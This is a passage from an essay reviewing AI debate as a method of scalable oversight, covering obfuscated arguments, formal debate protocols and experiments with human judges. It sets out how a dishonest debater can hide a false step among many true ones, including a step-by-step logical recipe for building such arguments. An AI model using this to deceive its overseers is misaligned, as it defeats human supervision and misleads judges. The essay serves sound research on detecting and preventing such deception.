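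Barnes had first tried making debaters write down every claim they might need, but this was unworkable. The solution, cross-examination, came through Chelsea Voss, who knew of a similar device in complexity theory. The team showed that, in theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

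Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters used a workaround. If an answer surprised the questioner, they went back to the original statement, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the early rounds would answer, but hadn't tried it when the write-up appeared.

By the end of 2020 the rules included several smaller repairs:

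- A debater could make claims that were all true but misleading together. The opponent could now turn the debate to whether those claims really supported the answer.
- A dishonest debater could stall by steering into the same pointless question again and again. Choosing the next topic now cost a small part of the debater's score. An honest debater who knew where the error lay would earn the cost back by exposing it, and a dishonest one with no error to find would not.
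- A debater could win by being overconfident. If an event has a 98% chance, someone who gives it 99.99% looks better than someone who says 98%, in 98 cases out of 100. The new rules scored the probabilities themselves. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so comes out behind.

### An error that neither side can find

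Barnes ran into a different kind of problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the error was.

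Barnes and Christiano named the problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. An obfuscated argument has a few false steps among very many true ones, so both debaters can know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be well on the way to factoring the number.

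They also give a recipe that works in formal logic. A liar wants to defend F, which is false. The liar picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The two claims, A and "if A, then F", together imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The liar then defends each claim in a similar way, using a fresh unsettled statement for each. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. Two levels give four claims and ten levels give 1,024, but in both cases only one claim is false.

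An honest debater who has to guess at each of the ten forks will reach the false claim, on average, once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge examines a true claim and the liar wins. Checking 100 of the claims at random instead would still miss the false one about 90% of the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the honest side may have to check every step, in which case recursion saves no work.

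Rejecting every argument this long unless somebody has checked all of it would also reject unchecked honest arguments, which may have 1,024 steps that are all true and all necessary. A dishonest critic can say, just as an honest one would, that there is a mistake somewhere but it is too hard to find. A random check finds a true step 99.9% of the time in the obfuscated argument and every time in the honest one. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases, so any rule that accepts one argument also accepts the other.

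Not all long arguments are this fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways Alice could claim that most papers in a field support a conclusion. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support it, one misreported paper can overturn the claim, and checking one of her 50 at random may have only a 2% chance of finding it. If she says two-thirds support it when the majority doesn't, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking one of the papers she cites at random then has at least a one in four chance of catching her, and ten checks will catch her about 94% of the time. Later protocols depend on this difference.

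Experts often can't offer a robust argument of this kind to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano note that a physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The physicist's confidence rests partly on concepts and instincts built up over many problems. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two of their questions, one had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on an individual claim.

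### How well the evidence supports the problem

In the 2018 proof, adding an opponent extended the problems a judge could decide from NP to PSPACE. Nearly all of that gain disappears if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, as realistic debaters are. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a close relative of NP in which the judge checks one written proof and may use random numbers.

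It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan that they had mostly written such arguments and looked them over, and hadn't established the result firmly enough that others should have to believe it. Some of the arguments in mechanics, which she knew well, seemed wrong to her, though she might not have been able to convince a judge. She wouldn't have known what a normal argument looked like in quantum physics.

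She was still unsure in 2025. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that her general recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her trials might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more confident. They say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the trials, and take this as a sign that trained debaters may come to use it too. The pipe debate fits that description, but the trials were a handful of debates among researchers who were looking for ways to break the rules, so we can't tell from them how often trained models would obfuscate.

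### Was the programme making excuses?

Obfuscated arguments contradict prediction 6, that an honest debater needs no more computation than a dishonest one. The liar in the example needs only a supply of unsettled statements, while the honest debater may need to search the entire argument. For such arguments, telling the lie is easier than refuting it, which is the reverse of the programme's core claim.

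The people who found the failure had the most reason to hide it. Christiano had helped to invent debate, and Irving gave feedback on the 2020 post. The earlier write-up described a negative result as a clearly defined problem showing that debate can't work for some class of questions, and it listed arguments too big for either debater as the next problem to tackle. Months later, Barnes and Christiano published the problem without a fix and called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They credited Irving and others, who had warned years before that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The trials also showed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, with arguments that looked honest.

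The earlier rule changes are harder to assess. Dividing debates into rounds was hardly a rescue, since the 2018 theory already relied on narrowing a dispute to one claim, which free text had failed to do. Cross-examination has the best case for being progressive. It came from an idea in complexity theory, extended the class of questions that debate could settle in principle, and led to a definite prediction that liars who relied on ambiguity would contradict themselves. The researchers said that it seemed to help in several practical examples. But they had designed it around problems like the iceberg and published no test on fresh questions with judges who hadn't seen the earlier debates. By Lakatos's standard, it was a theoretical advance with very little empirical confirmation.

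The smaller repairs look more like ordinary debugging. The payment rule and the scoring rule each have a clear rationale, and each implies that a particular dishonest tactic should stop working, but nobody measured whether it did. Calling these repairs ad hoc would be harsh, but they don't count in the programme's favour either. The work ended with an unsolved problem rather than a set of rules that met the 90% target.

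The researchers could have kept the claim that honesty wins every proper debate by declaring long, fragile arguments improper, which would have been a truly ad hoc fix. Barnes and Christiano considered banning suspicious arguments but saw no obvious way to do so without banning honest ones too. Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", and by then she had stopped working on it.

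## Protocols built to overcome obfuscated arguments

After 2020, debate theorists had to deal with dishonest debaters whose arguments contained errors that neither side could find. Four results published between 2023 and 2026 address this problem or work around it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is an author of all four. Three of the results change the rules so that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, and the fourth calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. All four are purely mathematical, with no experiments.

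### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say. Only the judge asks actual people, so the number of questions it asks measures how much human work supervision takes.

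Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which need human judgement. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side does work proportional to T log T, which is little more than doing the task. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. A liar loses even with unlimited computing power, because Bob can go through the list and find the bad step. For tasks of this kind, the theorem removes the liar's computational advantage, which satisfies prediction 6.

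People don't always agree, so a second protocol has Alice state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

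This protocol also stops Alice from picking convenient random events, which the 2018 theory did not prevent. Each debater supplies a random number without seeing the other's. The two numbers together determine the outcome of the step, so neither debater can control it.

Small errors can still add up. If Alice misstates each of T probabilities by 1/T, no single step looks wrong, but the final answer may change completely. The theorem therefore covers only tasks where shifting every human probability by up to δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

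A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published recipe has the judge collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because the judge must detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's probability. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so this figure is a poor guide to how many judgements would be needed in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the number would be small.

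The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the branching debates in which they arise. The main drawback is narrower scope, because Alice has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Branching let the 2018 theorem cover arguments far too long for anyone to write. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

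### Betting on where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving went back to branching arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, defends a claim, and Bob, the estimator, rates its parts:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. His later estimates can depend on whether the earlier subclaims hold.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
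4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until it reaches something a person can judge.

Alice scores when Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted, for instance by rating a claim unlikely and then rating the evidence that would establish it likely. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice scores if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted. Bob's score is the negative of hers. The stakes more than double each round, so one late success for Alice outweighs all her earlier losses.

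Bob only has to express the right amount of doubt here, whereas the older rules required him to point to the false subclaim. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says one of these ratings is too low and a person then checks that subclaim, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing.

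The proof extends this idea to any strategy Alice might use. For each strategy, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't tell from the right answers and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. To construct him, the proof starts with crude estimates and corrects them whenever Alice could tell the difference. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps Bob's strategy manageable. But the corrections use the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without showing how to find him.

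### Stable decompositions

An honest Alice needs a further condition. Suppose she defends a true claim that depends on all 100 of its subclaims. Bob can insist that the claim is false while rating each subclaim 99% likely, arguing that exactly one is wrong but he doesn't know which. His estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, but each subclaim estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

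A stable decomposition prevents this by limiting how far small errors in the subclaims can move the conclusion. The general condition is that if the probability of each subclaim changes by at most ε, the probability of the main claim changes by at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. The 2025 post used a strict version, which Beth Barnes summarised in a comment there as requiring the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error among the subclaims.

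Independent evidence can supply this kind of stability. If three pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three come from one unreliable source, the majority is no more reliable than any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving use a majority-vote construction from John von Neumann to prove that an argument always has a stable version if there is enough independent evidence for each basic judgement.

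Stability matters only when Alice is honest. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to win, but a lying Alice still gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The theorem also requires that Alice know the correct answer to every subclaim she makes, and that Bob have roughly the same knowledge and methods as Alice, for example because both are copies of one model. Irving accepted, in reply to a commenter, that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob had no defence against.

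### Two weaknesses in the 2025 guarantee

Under these conditions, the theorem implies that if training reaches equilibrium, Alice will answer honestly on all but a small fraction of questions. Li and colleagues point out two ways this guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones.

The guarantee is average-case, meaning it applies to a collection of questions as a whole. A model that is honest on 99% of them can meet this standard and still lie every time a rare subject comes up. A worst-case guarantee covers each question separately, which protects better if the rare questions are the dangerous ones.

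It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can beat her, but each Alice may require a different Bob, just as every move in rock-paper-scissors has a winning reply but no move beats all the others. A dominant strategy, by contrast, is best whatever the opponent does.

The difference matters in training because both models keep changing. Bob has to learn the right response to Alice's current strategy, and that response may be out of date once her strategy changes. Brown-Cohen and Irving recommend training methods designed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, which in practice means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The first attempt to train language models with this protocol produced behaviour that did not match the equilibrium theory.

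### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues turned to the judge's workload. They defined Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect in the question and transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

Their protocol treats a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number and Alice's values for its two inputs and output. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

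The same method can shorten other debates. Alice writes out the calculation that the original judge would have done, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a debate can decide a question efficiently exactly when the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the question's length.

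The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who inspects k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions in the input. If the answer might depend on any of n bits, k must be at least about log₂ n. Inspecting bits at random would save at most three queries. The paper gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is slightly optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size and, by the paper's own formula, larger circuits may need more.

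This theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. It also assumes that Alice knows exactly how the judge reaches a verdict, and the paper leaves open what happens when the judge is opaque, as people and language models are. The most surprising consequence is in pure mathematics. If anyone found a function in NP that needed log₂ n + 6 queries, it would require circuits of at least 8n gates, while the best proven lower bound for any function in NP is about 5n. This recalls Lakatos's complaint about Carnap, because the theory has become richer without getting any closer to supervising a real model.

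### Checking papers at random

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues returns to debaters with limited computing power. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she must also say which of them are true. Her conclusion must follow from these answers by an agreed rule, such as a majority vote. Bob then either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

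Bob measures how much Alice's conclusion depends on small errors using fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would overturn her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, making the total as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. This total is the sensitivity, and Alice loses if it exceeds a limit ρ set in advance. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong must form a sensitive set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

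These weights explain the difference between the two claims about 99 papers. If Alice says that 66 of them (two-thirds) support her when the majority is really against her, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, and one random check has at least a 17/66 chance of catching her, or a little over 1/4. If she says 50, she may be wrong about only one, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and Bob can be certain of catching her only by checking them all.

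The saving grows when arguments have several levels. Suppose the soundness of each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those depends on 99 more, with two-thirds favourable every time. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints. A single debate follows one path through the tree, and Alice answers 297 subclaims along the way. The debate catches a liar if Bob picks a false item three times in a row, which has a chance of at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. After N debates, the chance of missing the lie is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which falls to 5% at about 190 debates. So about 190 human judgements give 95% confidence, while an exhaustive check would take nearly a million.

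The table applies the same calculation to other majorities, with the liar hiding her errors as well as possible.

| Items Alice says are favourable, at each level | Chance that one check finds a false item | Chance that a three-level debate catches the lie | Debates needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 | 1 in 2.2 | 1 in 11 | 30 |
| 66 of 99 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 |
| 60 of 99 | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 162 | 485 |
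| 50 of 99 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |

Deeper arguments require many more debates, even when they are robust. With two-thirds of the evidence favourable and ten levels instead of three, Bob would need about three million debates.

The new protocol overcomes both weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guaranteed chance of catching a lie applies to every individual question, and Bob uses the same method whatever Alice does. An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition always wins. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides. Prover-estimator debate was designed in the belief that only an average-case guarantee was possible, so the new protocol corrects an earlier expectation within the programme.

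### A thinner role for the opponent

In the October protocol, Bob doesn't need to know whether any of Alice's answers are right. He solves a small optimisation problem and then chooses at random, which a short program could do for the judge. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over the 2018 theorem, where Bob had to find the flaw himself. But it also removes most of the original contest, in which an equally skilled opponent exposed the lie, and makes the protocol look more like a random audit of one model's work.

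In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater. One of their protocols lets a single untrusted model prove that it has carried out a long computation correctly, provided that errors in a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, however, while Li's team lets Alice devise her decomposition as she goes. But if one model and some random checks are enough for robust arguments, debate's success with such arguments would be weak evidence for the programme's core claim that an opponent makes lying harder than telling the truth.

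The October theorem also assumes that human judges give fixed yes-or-no answers that an honest Alice can predict. If raters instead gave an unpredictable wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. The judge would have to compare her loss rate with an honest debater's, which takes several hundred debates. The 2023 protocol handled inconsistent raters explicitly, and a similar approach might work here, but Li and colleagues don't prove that it would.

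Consistent bias is harder to deal with, because if people always misjudge a certain kind of question, even an exhaustive check of the tree gives the wrong answer. Irving made this point about debate in general when a commenter raised the issue in 2025. A protocol of this kind speeds up an evaluation that people could in principle do in full, so it normally has the same flaws as that evaluation.

### Why cleverer sampling won't help

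Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their protocol. It holds even when Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see the entire tree of subclaims, and they can choose each question to people based on earlier answers. Suppose the sensitivity at every step is at least ρ, the tree has d levels, and each endpoint has a different question. Then for any checking method that uses m questions, there is an alternative set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the method's chance of accepting Alice's claim by at most m/ρᵈ.

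The reason is that, for any checker that asks m questions, there is a set of endpoints in the tree where errors would together overturn the conclusion, but the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of looking at even one of them. If the errors are there and the checker has few questions, it usually sees exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true. To be right 95% of the time both when the claim is true and when these errors are present, it needs at least 0.9ρᵈ questions. For the three-level example with ρ = 4, that is 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 190, so better sampling could reduce the number by a factor of about three at most.

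The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box, as in all earlier theory of debate. Classical theorems show that a weak checker can verify very hard computations with the help of a single untrusted prover, but the method involves rewriting the computation as algebra, which requires access to its code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could rewrite human judgement this way.

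They suggest that a protocol might get past the barrier by making real use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by assuming something about how human judgements relate to one another. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, though it is hard to see why human opinions would. An AI judge has code that someone could read, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues class language models among the opaque judges in their work on query complexity. For now, the theorem gives researchers a good reason to study what else they know about the judge instead of looking for better ways to sample from a tree of claims.

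### Does "stable" only mean "easy"?

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate, but in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post she said that it didn't solve the examples that had raised the problem and shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem was. The stability condition excluded any argument in which errors could accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

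The 2026 formula supports her argument. In the logical recipe that she and Christiano published, every claim needs both of its two parts, so its sensitivity is 2. Over ten levels, the new protocol therefore guarantees only a 1/2¹⁰ chance of catching the lie, the same chance the honest debater already had by guessing. The protocol can still handle chains of necessary steps if the judge sets ρ high enough, but it then takes no less work than checking every step. The lower bound implies that no other black-box protocol can save much work either.

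Barnes wanted a protocol that could identify when the debaters would quickly notice any flaw. Two mathematicians may see at once whether a proposed lemma is true, which gives them good reason to trust a long proof even though a single error would ruin it. The October protocol can't use that kind of knowledge, because it doesn't take Bob's opinion of the lemma into account.

The examples have changed too. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated their work with laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. That sensitivity to small errors makes them about as unstable as a task can be. By 2026 the leading example was quantitative social science, with a majority vote over published papers. Even such a project has fragile parts, since one mistake in the code can reverse a result.

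Li and colleagues reply that the restriction is natural where evidence is fuzzy. An argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements, and would collapse if any one of them were wrong, doesn't deserve much confidence. Scientists who combine studies routinely check whether leaving one out would change the conclusion. This is a good reason to distrust fragile arguments built on uncertain judgements, but it is less persuasive for proofs and software, where people can be nearly certain of each step. Some of those tasks don't need debate, because a proof checker or tests can supply the reward. Contracts and security reviews are harder to dismiss, since one error can undermine them and they also need human judgement.

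The stability condition also resembles an earlier one, which is a reason not to call it an excuse. The 2023 theorem already limited how much small changes in human judgement could alter the final answer, in order to cope with raters who disagree. Stability applies much the same limit at each level of a branching argument.

Stability is also a legitimate repair by the standard of Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, rather than the monster-barring he criticised, though it covers fewer arguments than the 2018 theorem appeared to. The condition came from asking which step of the proof fails when errors are thinly spread. Bob can calculate the sensitivity of Alice's decomposition before anyone knows whether her claim is true, so the label "stable" doesn't depend on the honest side having won. The condition also led to new results, including the equivalence with fractional block sensitivity, the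 worst-case guarantee and the lower bound.

Its empirical support is much weaker. The October theorem implies that lies should become harder to catch, at a rate it specifies, as arguments become more sensitive and have more levels. Researchers could test this with real debaters, but those who derived the theorem have not.

### Which real tasks qualify

No one has shown that a realistic task has stable arguments throughout. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work leaves open whether most questions have such arguments. They also ask how often people can find independent evidence in practice, and whether a weaker condition would be enough.

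A sensitivity calculation only partly answers the second question, because it doesn't test the rule for combining subclaims. If journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, all 66 supporting papers could be sound and the claim could still be false. Bob would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the error would be in the rule that a majority of published papers settles the matter. To notice that error, someone would have to know how the papers came to be published.

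Reviews of large scientific literatures are the most promising candidates because they can draw on many separate studies, and long deductions are the clearest failures. Barnes gives a further counterexample from Christiano, in which a model that learned to translate without training on paired texts might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument to give a judge. She thinks such cases may be rare.

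Irving agreed in the same discussion that the field needed data sets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, Irving's coauthor on related problems, suggested asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

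## Experiments with human judges

The theorems take human judgement as given, so only experiments can show whether people reach better verdicts after watching a debate. The physics trials of 2019 and 2020 ended without measuring this. In the first controlled comparisons, in 2022, the arguments did not improve the judges' verdicts.

### Short debates about long stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a reading test on long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, during which they could skim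 the story.

The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments.

The two arguments on each question had been written separately and didn't respond to each other, so the researchers suggested that debate might need a real exchange. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having professional writers add rebuttals. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. With only the story and extracts, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong, which wasn't a statistically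 significant difference. They had scored 72.8% after the opening arguments, so the rebuttals made no difference either.

These results count against prediction 1, that debate beats direct judging, and the second study does not support prediction 4, that extra rounds help. But the judges could look at the story themselves and already had the most relevant passages, so the arguments may have added little.

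### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read the story but showed the judge only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Many later experiments copied this information asymmetry. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could lie about the story but couldn't pass off invented text as a quotation.

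The judge could also ask questions. The debate went on until the judge chose to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round, so the debaters always had to expect another reply. They were also more skilled. Of the 19 people who took part as debaters and judges, 12 belonged to New York University's debating team and six to the research team.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the opponent made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the sessions as independent even though the same 19 people produced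 them all.

The debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8% in consultancies), so the judges didn't do better simply by reading more of it. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make this mistake less often, though they accept that dishonest debaters would improve too.

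Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 made the arguments. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

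### A fair test or a rescue?

Researchers began hiding the story from judges after two failures and before a success, and Lakatos's criteria are meant to assess this kind of change. Michael and colleagues argued that judges who could skim the story might have paid little attention to the debate, and that judging without the text is closer to supervising a system that knows far more than its supervisor. Julian Michael added a practical reason in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Ideally, researchers would test whether debate can bring real non-experts up to the level of experts, but repeatable tests of this are hard to build, so a judge who hasn't read the story stands in for the non-expert.

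The idea of hiding material from the judge also predated the failures. The 2018 MNIST game hid the image, and the programme's original plan had debaters reveal short extracts from long texts. The change could also have failed, as the GPT-4 results showed.

However, the 2023 experiment changed the length of the debates, the judge's role and the debaters' skill at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. It also used a different comparison. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments helped a judge who already had the story and the extracts. In 2023, a judge without a debate would have had to guess, so doing better than chance was not much of an achievement. In the 2022 study with one round of arguments, judges did best when they had extracts but no arguments, and the 2023 experiment had no equivalent condition.

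Hiding the material from judges was a fair test of a narrower claim, that an opponent helps a judge who depends on the experts for all the evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues have since supported that claim by finding the same advantage over consultancy with human judges and model debaters. The narrower claim would be an ad hoc rescue only if someone used it to dismiss the 2022 results, which still stand for judges who can consult the material themselves. Many future supervisors will be in that position, able to open the code or research report but not to understand all of it.

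### Judges who already have an opinion

In 91% of debates in the 2023 experiment, judges began with no strong opinion to overcome, between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues instead recruited 68 judges with existing views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o had relevant sources to cite and argued either both sides or one randomly chosen side, over three rounds. Judges could ask questions, and they gave a verdict before and after the rounds.

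| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions. Judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy overall. The gap was 15 points among mainstream judges and just under five among sceptics, where it wasn't statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a larger benefit for mainstream judges, but accuracy rose by about seven points during debates in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

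The study is weaker evidence about correcting prejudice than its design suggests, because the sceptics were almost as accurate as the other judges before they heard any arguments. Their general views on the pandemic had little effect on how well they judged these claims. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. By the paper's figures, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. If they responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, their accuracy would match debate's 70% when the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time. A model with good sources might well manage that.

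### Trusting the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, should be the standard comparison. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 suggested an answer to each question, and the freelancers knew it was right most of the time but not always. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. They would have been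 right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

When GPT-4 was wrong, researching its answer often made people more confident in it. Many took their failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. This was partly sensible, since they knew the model was usually right, but it meant that their checking did little to catch its errors.

This experiment had no opponent, so it doesn't test debate. In a preliminary experiment that came closer, 192 people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering, and half of them also read one argument for each option. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, both below the 75% that the model scored alone.

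Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outscored both unassisted people and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that didn't. The participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Someone who knows half the answers and defers to a model that gets 60% of the rest right will score 80% without catching any of the model's mistakes. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

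This explanation rests only on a correlation, and harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in the QuALITY half of the study, where people couldn't have known the answers in advance. But the explanation shows how a team can outperform both of its members without one supervising the other.

### Unfamiliar science

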